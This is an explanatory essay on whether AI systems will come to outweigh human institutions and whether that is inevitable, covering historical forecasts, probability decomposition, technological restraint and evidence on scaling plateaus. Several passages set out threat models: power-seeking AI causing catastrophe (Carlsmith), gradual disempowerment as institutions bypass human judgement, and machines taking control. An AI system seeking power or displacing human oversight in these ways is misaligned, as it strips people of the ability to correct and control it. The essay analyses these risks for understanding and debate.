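# Will AI systems come to outweigh human institutions, and is that inevitable?

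## What the claim says and how to split it into parts that can be checked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes thought when people do it, and also the name for those machines. Almost since the field began, some of its members have expected such machines to overtake human ability. This expectation often comes with another, that AI systems will then decide more of what happens in the world than governments, companies and courts do. The boldest form of the claim adds that nothing can prevent this. Some leading figures in AI say it is "only a matter of time" before machines overtake human ability, according to Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), an explainer for general readers. It is harder to establish how many people in the field privately expect AI systems to outweigh human institutions as a result.

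The claim combines statements about technology, organisations and what people will choose. Evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others, so judging the whole claim requires checking each statement separately.

### The basic terms

Most of today's leading AI systems are built on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Engineers train these models rather than writing their abilities by hand. During training, the model makes predictions about a vast body of text, a procedure measures the error, and many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers reduce it. Compute is the number of calculations needed to train or run a model. Scaling means improving AI by using more compute, more data and larger models.

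An institution is a lasting organisation or body of rules through which people act together, such as a ministry, a court, a company or an electoral system. Institutions outlive their members, but so far they have depended on their members to do the work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, most simply, AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes it as systems generally smarter than humans, while the researcher David Krueger, quoted in Scienceline, defines it as AI "able to do anything a human can". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from the psychology of intelligence testing, each worth 10%. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025 that has since been overtaken, scored 57% in total and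 zero for storing new long-term memories. The score is not an economic measure, so a full score would not by itself predict that AI replaces workers. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, on the ground that human cognition is not general either, and favours speed of adaptation to new tasks.

The answer can depend on the definition chosen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance but failed under three other families of definition. It could not be judged under a fifth, economic family without data on whether AI was replacing labour. One author did the scoring, with no second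 rater, but that alone is unlikely to explain such different results. Forecasts also depend on the definition. In a survey of experts that the paper cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Superintelligence is a higher level of capability. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. For a question about institutions, the comparison must also include organisations, since a ministry or a large firm can do things that no single member could. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that an AI that outperforms the best individual workers need not outperform the best human groups equipped with the best tools.

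### Butler, Turing and Good

The expectation is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler under the name "Cellarius". Butler applied the theory of evolution to machines. He argued that they had developed far faster than animals or plants, and that usefulness to people acted on them as natural selection acts on living things, so people were breeding their own successors. People would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would treat them kindly because they needed them for feeding, repair and above all reproduction. He called this outcome "simply a question of time". Butler then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke,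 but its argument from a trend is serious, and so is its idea that people have lost their dominance once they can no longer undo the arrangement.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, took up Butler's theme in talks in 1951. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Mocking AI Panic*, a later article, quotes him calling the prospect "remote" but not "astronomically remote". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

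The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, described how machines could overtake people in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. No one built such a machine in the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would.

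Writers who quote Good often omit his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* and reports that Good later changed his mind. Good's 1965 paper opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition meant people could not prevent the machines from taking over.

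Good's mechanism concerns ability. It doesn't explain how a very capable machine would come to run a treasury or a court. The conclusion he reached in 1998 also needs the premise about competition between states.

### Possible, likely, likely soon, inevitable

People who discuss the subject often slide between four statements:

- It is possible: nothing in physics or in the nature of minds rules it out.
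- It is likely: the chance is better than even, at some date or other.
- It is likely soon: the chance is better than even within a stated period, such as twenty years.
- It is inevitable: it will happen whatever people realistically decide.

Turing's remark about the millennium separates "if" from "when". A person can also expect something soon without thinking it inevitable, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, does. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI writes that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and that it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with present methods. It also holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent this.

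Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) moves from "possible" to "inevitable" in one sentence: "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "Singularity" for the point at which intelligence greater than human drives progress and older ways of predicting the future fail. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. This is a premise about how governments and firms behave, and it needs its own evidence, separate from evidence that such intelligence is possible. Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never come, and that people could still shape the conditions in which it began.

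An outcome can be very likely without being inevitable. Suppose a forecaster gives an outcome a 95% chance because she expects no government to try to stop it. If governments did try, the probability would fall, so her forecast gives no reason to think that trying is useless. Policy advisers often see the two ideas confused, since "this will almost certainly happen" can sound like "there is no point in acting."

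### Three tests for "outweigh"

AI outweighs human institutions when AI systems, instead of people acting through institutions, decide what happens, and people cannot reverse it. Greater ability alone does not give AI systems that power. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but they do not govern anything. Three features of an institution help show how close it is to being outweighed in this sense.

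The first thing to check is whose work an institution depends on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people through two channels. The explicit one is that people vote, buy, strike and boycott. The other is that institutions need human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long without failing. This second channel is easy to miss because it has always been present. For over a century, about 60% of national output in the United States has gone to pay for labour. A state that drew its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens represented. A practical test is to compare what would stop if an institution's staff stayed at home for a month with what would stop if its AI systems went offline for as long.

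The next thing to check is whose decisions stand without human review. Job titles and legal powers are a poor guide to this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a path on which people keep their votes and formal authority while actual power moves elsewhere. In this account, institutions treat human judgement as a bottleneck and bypass it. People then lose the skill and standing to contest AI decisions, which makes further bypassing look reasonable. This is a theoretical argument, not a measurement, but it helps identify where to measure. In an invented example, a benefits official signs 600 AI recommendations a day, spending less than a minute on each, and overturns none. The official has the authority, but the AI system in effect makes the decisions. The lack of reversals could also mean that the recommendations are good, so an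 auditor would insert some faulty ones and count how many the official catches.

The last test is whether people can reverse both the decisions and the delegation itself. This takes more than a legal right to switch a system off. Somebody has to know how to do the work without it, and the institution has to be able to bear the cost of the change. People can be disempowered without being miserable. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people stay wealthy while their share of economic influence shrinks, and *Gradual Disempowerment* applies the word "disempowered" to people who can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Human extinction is a separate outcome, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyzes it separately.

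An institution can meet some of these tests and not others. Modern markets depend heavily on trading algorithms, which place orders that no person reviews. But the people who run an exchange can still halt trading, and regulators can change the rules before it resumes, so the algorithms do not outweigh these markets.

### Four parts and their arithmetic

With these tests in hand, the claim divides into four parts, each of which assumes the ones before it:

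1. AI surpasses people at most cognitive work.
2. If so, AI takes over the work that runs institutions.
3. If so, people lose the decisive say in what those institutions do.
4. If so, nobody halts or reverses the change.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses a related argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then sorts the futures in which humanity survives by which premise fails. Four parts suit the question about institutions better, because a single premise about becoming powerful would combine the steps from skill to adoption and from adoption to authority.

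The probability of the whole is the product of the four, provided that each figure is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier parts have come true. Suppose, with figures invented for the example, that a reader gives the four parts 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

This reader finds each part more likely than not but should still think the whole claim is probably false. Four equally likely parts would each need a probability of about 0.84 for the whole to reach even odds, and almost 0.99 for it to reach 95%. The product also can't exceed its smallest factor, so someone who gives "nobody halts or reverses it" a one in five chance can't give the whole claim more than that, however impressive the technology is. Calling the outcome inevitable requires more than a high overall probability, because the last part would have to hold under every realistic decision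 people might make.

Carlsmith used this method to estimate the probability that AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions would cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. He assigned his six conditional premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. With low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and a year later he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%. His question is narrower than the one about institutions, since people could also lose the decisive say to AI systems that do exactly what their owners ask. The method applies to both questions, but its result can change greatly with the probabilities chosen.

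### The opposite mistake

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost anything look unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at about 2%. Trump passed the first four. By Silver's figures his chance should then have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 74%, and he went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, used the case to describe what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which he attributes to three errors. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so every added stage pulls the product down, and ten stages at 0.8 each come to about 0.11.

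The four-part split is open to all three errors. If AI has surpassed people at most cognitive work, employers have strong reasons to use it, and earlier attempts to hold it back have probably failed. A reader who takes that seriously might raise the last three invented figures to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which would raise the total from 0.30 to 0.45. The split also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist interviewed by Scienceline, worries that people will overestimate AI systems and let them make decisions they are not capable of making. Institutions could in that way hand over decisions to AI that had not surpassed people. The product of the four parts is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a full estimate.

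People dispute whether "fallacy" is the right word. Yudkowsky had also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional all along, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a trap. In the same discussion, a participant in a forecasting tournament recalled that its best forecasters routinely multiplied the probabilities of stages. The multiplication rule is sound, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Carlsmith, who knew the objection, answered that using very few premises also causes a problem, because it obscures how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. He reworked his six premises as three and again got about 5%, but doubted that this proved much because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six.

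A reader can take similar precautions with the claim about institutions. One is to estimate the probability of the whole claim before multiplying the probabilities of its parts, and to look for the reason if the two results differ widely. Another is to consider the opposite outcome, asking how likely people are to keep the decisive say and how they would do so.

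## Testing the argument that advanced AI is a matter of when, not if

People in the field often treat the first of the four parts, that AI surpasses people at most cognitive work, as settled except for the date. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the passage that humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable". The usual argument for this view runs as follows:

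1. Human intelligence comes from physical processes in the brain, so a machine could match it.
2. The rewards for building such a machine are very large.
3. Many companies and states compete for those rewards.
4. Therefore, sooner or later, somebody will build it.

The premises imply that advanced AI is possible and that people have reasons to try to build it, but not that it will be built. To reach that conclusion, supporters must also assume, and often don't state, that human research can find a workable design and that nobody will permanently stop everyone from building it.

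### Possible in principle

The brain is a physical organ that produces general intelligence. Unless thinking depends on something outside physics, some arrangement of matter can do what a brain does, and there is no obvious reason it would have to grow from an embryo. This argument concerns what a machine can do, so it holds even if, as some philosophers believe, consciousness needs living tissue. A drug designed by a machine can work whether or not the machine feels anything. Human ability is also unlikely to be the ceiling, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on food as a brain does.

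This premise is strong, but the existence of brains does not show how hard it is to build a substitute, or whether present methods lead to one. The claim that "somebody will build it" also leaves unclear what "it" is. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near. A forecaster can avoid this objection by predicting abilities instead of machines, for example that some system will do most cognitive work as well as people do.

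### Bostrom's conjecture and its condition

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom reasons that neglecting a line of research only delays its results. Researchers may reach the same capability by an indirect route, or general advances in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

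Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people work on it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while the rest of science continues. A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence would be an exception of the second kind, and some of the pauses, bills and treaties now under discussion aim at such a ban, or at least a delay. Using the conjecture as evidence that a ban must fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture assumes that no such exception occurs. Bostrom's reasoning does show why a ban would be hard to maintain, since the forbidden work becomes easier as general knowledge grows, and enforcement has to improve to keep up.

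The conjecture also gives no date. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers have a 2% chance of success in each decade for as long as they keep working. The chance that they have succeeded after n decades is

1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 18% after a century, 64% after five centuries and 98% after two thousand years. Someone who accepts these figures should agree that success is "only a matter of time" and still bet heavily against it this century.

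The argument also depends heavily on the condition that efforts continue. Suppose that each decade also brings a 1% chance that the work ends for good, through a collapse of civilisation or a lasting prohibition. Success is then twice as likely as a permanent end to the work, so the chance that it ever comes falls from near-certainty to 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or about 67%.

Bostrom writes that having a capability does not imply that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. So even if his conjecture about what capabilities people will obtain is true, it supports only the first part of the claim about institutions.

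### Competition as a filter

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss a claim, but in a 2015 article the political scientist Allan Dafoe treated it as a family of claims, some of them sound. He proposed a mechanism that he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some of these bring wealth or military strength, and societies that adopt them can outgrow or conquer those that do not. Other societies copy these technologies and practices to avoid that fate. After enough time, the technologies in wide use are the ones that helped their users compete, whether or not anybody wanted that result.

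Dafoe's account also explains why historians disagree about how much choice people have. They study history at different scales, and their conclusions can each be correct at the scale they study. Decisions and accidents matter a great deal in the history of a single laboratory over five years, but over several centuries of rivalry between states, few societies can refuse a decisive weapon and remain independent.

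Competitive pressure to adopt a technology depends on conditions that can change. It is stronger in some periods than in others, and it falls if rivals reach an agreement they can verify. Competition also favors adopters only if the technology benefits them. It can remove a practice that harms its users only after some of them have been harmed, so it can't protect against a machine whose first failure ruins everyone.

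Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, uses simple games to show how much depends on this danger. Grace is a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future course of AI. In her games two players each decide whether to build, and building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything both players have. If neither builds, both score zero. The other scores for one player are as follows:

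| Chance of destruction | Builds alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Always build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Do as the rival does |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 | Never build |

If p is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20p, which beats the payoff of zero from neither player building only when p is below 45%. Building against a rival who also builds yields −1 − 10p, which beats the −10 from holding back as long as p is below 90%. When p is between 45% and 90%, each player wants to hold back if the other does and build if the other builds, so communication and trust can determine which outcome they reach.

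The payoffs are invented, and Grace does not claim to know which game matches the real world. Players also act on their own estimates of the danger, so a government that puts the risk at 5% will build even if the true figure is 60%. With many players, one optimist may be enough to start the race. Still, the games show that having competitors does not by itself make it rational to race, so a supporter of the argument also has to show that the builders expect to survive and profit.

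### The evidence from simultaneous invention

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes a bolder case than Bostrom or Dafoe. Its authors write for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation", so people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose now. They picture technology as a tree in which each invention depends on earlier ones, like the "tech tree" in the computer game *Civilization*. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* recounts a story that the game's designer, Sid Meier, put his version together after cursory research and intended to replace it later.

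Their main evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert K. Merton concluded that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Barnett and colleagues add that separate civilisations came to similar solutions, such as the irrigated farming and tax bureaucracies of the Aztecs and the Spanish. Their example from AI is that the compute for a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020,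 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had fallen ill in January 1876, the world would still have had the telephone. By the same reasoning, a single company that refuses to build AI agents able to replace workers probably changes little. But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult, so their success is little evidence of what happens when governments forbid a line of work or scientists agree to leave it alone. The sample is also biased, because a list of simultaneous inventions includes only things that people invented. Technologies that several groups could have developed but none did are much harder to find and count.

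Inventions also don't always come soon after they become possible. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, and people had noticed similar effects of mould many times over the preceding millennia. Penicillin was eventually developed, so the case is better evidence that a technology can be delayed than that it may never arrive.

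*Are Technologies Inevitable* takes a middle position. It starts from a thought experiment by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked whether evolution would take the same path if we could rewind it and run it again. The essay argues that in technology, an early lead, often gained by luck, can decide which of many possible designs people go on to improve, so policy has a large influence over timing, order and detail. But major kinds of technology would probably still appear in some form, partly because nature has the same regularities however people discover them. If this is right, a rerun of history might well include thinking machines, but they might not be large language models, and they might come a century earlier or later.

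Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the Mechanize essay ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. He grants that humanity is not well coordinated now, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate choice and argues that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can already steer technological progress by developing some technologies before others.

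Barnett and colleagues leave one choice open, which is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. That choice matters more than they allow, because if institutions need twenty years to prepare, thirty years would be enough and five would not. They recommend speed because they expect full automation to bring abundance and medical cures, but keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, complains that they give almost no argument for expecting such a good result. Keller is a self-described technodeterminist, so someone can accept most of the determinism and still reject the advice.

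### Technologies that people held back

Grace's main objection to inevitability is that people have slowed or avoided valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Regulators in the United States barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly think.

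Her colleagues at AI Impacts examined three cases in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The table below compares these with cloning and nuclear weapons, which both sides of the dispute cite.

| Technology | Reward for going ahead | Visibility of the work | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Slow; any competitive advantage takes decades | Low until a birth | Yes, for about one generation so far |
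| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, but substitutes exist | High from early in construction | For decades in some countries, never in others |
| Covid vaccine challenge trials | Up to trillions of dollars for society, much less for the drug makers | High, since regulators review the data | Until several vaccines had approval |
| Solar geoengineering | Trillions a year worldwide, about $10 billion for a large country | High outdoors, low on paper | Partly; the taboo on research broke in 2006 |
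| Nuclear weapons | Large and immediate | Partial | Not among the great powers; most states have none |

The most instructive of these cases is a form of geoengineering that would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit by mid-century at $1–10 trillion a year, about a thousand times as much. No country has done it. Until 2006, an informal taboo kept publications to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed fifty. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to run outdoor tests, but environmental groups helped to prevent them. Without tests, governments lacked the evidence of safety they would want before going ahead.

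The thousand-to-one ratio overstates the temptation, though. A single large country would gain perhaps $10 billion a year on top of its existing climate policies, roughly one to ten times the cost. The rest of the benefit would go to others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty about who could capture the value as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

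There are also signs that the restraint is weakening. Anja Chalmin's *Geoengineering the stratosphere* (2026) reports that funding for high-altitude research is "increasing massively". Chalmin writes for a group that campaigns against geoengineering and has reason to sound the alarm, but the subject has become respectable. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences published a primer on it, Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

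Countries restrained nuclear power individually. Italy banned it, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France built many. According to AI Impacts, safety rules in the United States raised construction costs about tenfold. These restrictions had a lasting effect, because engineers who build fewer plants learn less about building them cheaply, and expensive plants attract fewer buyers. Restricting the use of a technology can thus slow its development. This may work less well for AI, since a laboratory can improve a model without selling it widely.

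The challenge trials show how an institution can keep refusing something even when the benefit would be very large. Ethics boards and regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes wrong, get little credit when it goes well, and face almost no consequences for refusing something useful. AI Impacts suggests that similar review boards for AI might be worth considering.

Barnett and colleagues respond to most of this list. They say restraint is easy when a substitute works nearly as well, as coal and gas do for nuclear power. They also argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. They regard nuclear weapons as the proper test because nothing else did the same job, and many countries built them. They add that Britain could not stop its industrial machinery from spreading abroad in the nineteenth century,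 and that American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They conclude that people can only delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages.

This is a reasonable reading of the record, with two weaknesses. In the machinery and encryption cases, one country acted alone to limit the spread of something that already existed, so they are poor evidence about whether the leading states could jointly refrain from building something. The rule is also hard to test unless someone defines "overwhelming" in advance. Otherwise a supporter can explain away any successful restraint by saying the advantage must have been too small.

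The history of nuclear weapons offers evidence for both sides. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination, and most states have not built the weapons. But the argument is that *somebody* will build advanced AI, and one builder is enough to make that true. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them prevents most of the harm, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone.

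AI looks harder to hold back than most of these technologies on the three things the table compares. Its builders can capture much of the reward, and Microsoft had already put $10 billion into OpenAI when AI Impacts drew its lessons. Outsiders can recognise a reactor early in its construction, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. Governments can also sign a ban and break it in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons programme. A taboo works best when a field is young, before thousands of people have staked their careers on it. If the most capable systems continue to need very large facilities, inspection becomes easier and nuclear power becomes a better comparison.

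The historical record therefore rules out the general claim that people always build whatever is valuable. But it contains no clear case in which every capable state permanently gave up a technology that seemed likely to give each of them a fast and decisive advantage. Such cases would be rare anyway, because few technologies have ever seemed likely to give that kind of advantage.

### Whose interests the claim serves

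Some critics think that the word "inevitable" needs a political explanation more than a technical test. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (*Noema*, December 2025), James O'Sullivan describes a "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that executives present AGI as a force of nature, which hides the decisions and investments that make it more likely. When industry leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean that nobody can stop them. He also observes that for decades people have promised human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to justify enormous investment now but distant enough to postpone accountability.

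The complaint that technological determinism is antidemocratic predates the current AI boom. Dotson (2015) treated this antidemocratic slant as well known among scholars of technology. People who believe a technology is unavoidable see no decision about it to vote on. The journalist Karen Hao makes the same criticism of today's AI companies. In Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, her work is the background to a public database of lawsuits, worker organising and community campaigns against the industry.

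However, a claim can be true even when the speaker has an interest in it. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, which is a good reason to check its evidence carefully, but that doesn't change the dates of the first jet engines. Interest also doesn't explain every prediction of such machines, since MIRI expects them within decades and campaigns to stop them. The failed promises that O'Sullivan mentions are evidence against confident dates, but they leave open whether the machines will come eventually.

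A speaker's self-interest matters more when they give no argument. An executive who announces that AGI is coming may know things that outsiders don't, but also gains if investors and legislators believe it, so the announcement alone is weak evidence for or against the claim.

O'Sullivan's most useful point is that investors put in money because AGI seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other approaches to AI lose staff and funds. If he is right, the belief that advanced AI is inevitable makes it more likely, perhaps much more likely. But the outcome could also change if investors and governments came to believe something else.

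## Checking whether AI progress is levelling off

The argument that somebody will build advanced AI assumes that research can find a design that works. The most direct evidence against that assumption would be a plateau, a lasting slowdown in the growth of AI ability. Critics have repeatedly announced one since 2022. Researchers check for a plateau mainly with four kinds of measurement. Each misses something, so their results can differ without any being wrong.

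| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How well a model predicts text it has never seen | Whether it can do a given task, and what it gains from later training |
| Benchmark score | The share of a fixed set of problems it solves | Any progress once scores approach 100% |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time | Messy work, and work that depends on knowing an organisation |
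| Reliability | How often it succeeds when it repeats a task or meets a small variation | How hard a task it can manage at its best |

A real plateau should appear in most of these at once, on tests that still leave room for improvement, and last longer than the gap between two generations of models. A slowdown in only one may mean that researchers have moved their effort elsewhere.

### Prediction error and scaling laws

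Developers first train a language model to predict a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how they measure the result. They give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The model's error on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average error over all tokens, which are words or pieces of words, is called the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a 50% probability, and 0 for one that gave every correct token 100%.

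Scaling laws are formulas fitted to this error. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve as compute grew. Their fit for compute was

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where L is the error, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by about 21%. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the compute, or roughly a million times.

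Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a better fit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Their formula adds a constant for the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict every word that another person will write. The error must therefore level off as it approaches that constant, even if models keep improving as the formula predicts. The formula's constants apply only to one training method and one body of text, so a better method can shift the whole curve.

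Ten times the compute cuts average error by only 11%, but even a small cut can bring a large gain in ability. Even a weak model guesses most tokens in a passage correctly, so the improvement can fall mainly on the few hard ones, such as the next step of a proof, while the average barely moves.

Small gains also multiply over a long piece of work. OpenAI's GPT-4 had an error of about 0.91 on the company's main test set, and a later model cut this by 16%, to about 0.76. That raises the typical probability of the correct token only from about 40% to 47%, but over a passage of 100 tokens, the probability that the model gives to the whole correct text grows by a factor of e^(0.15 × 100), or more than three million. Similarly, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without a mistake 37% of the time, and at 99.5% per step this rises to 61%.

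Scaling laws don't predict which abilities will appear at which level of error. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's figures that nobody on Earth had made that prediction.

### The case for a plateau

In November 2024, *The Information* reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. Within days, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, told Reuters that the results from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. That December, he compared training data to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet and so the supply is limited, and predicted that pretraining in its existing form would end.

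In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that scaling is very inefficient if halving the error takes a million times the compute. On this view, the progress up to GPT-4 was impressive mainly because companies were willing to increase their spending steeply, and they can't keep that up forever.

Ord then applied the same scrutiny to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, the methods that took over from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to correct answers. Models trained this way can also reason at length before answering. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a gain requiring 100 times as much reasoning would require roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning is cheaper to add, but the developer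 or customer pays for it every time the model runs.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the opposite view of recent gains. A reader of that post suggested checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If a task that would take a person twice as long costs twice as much to run, the model keeps whatever price advantage it had over a person. Ord's concern is strongest where costs grow faster than task length.

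Other critics think present methods lack an essential idea. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. They need vastly more examples, and they can score highly on a test and then fail at a similar task.

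Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that a system trained mostly on text can't acquire a good model of the physical world, and that language models also lack lasting memory and the ability to plan. He has backed this with a calculation. If each token carries an independent chance e of taking an answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

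(1 − e)ⁿ.

If e is 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that every error is permanent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes can still reach a correct answer after making many of them, so the calculation fails to the extent that models learn to do this.

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the best-known early prediction of a plateau. Marcus argues that neural networks, the type of program behind language models, do well on cases close to their training data but fail unpredictably elsewhere, and that more data will not fix this. He proposes combining neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

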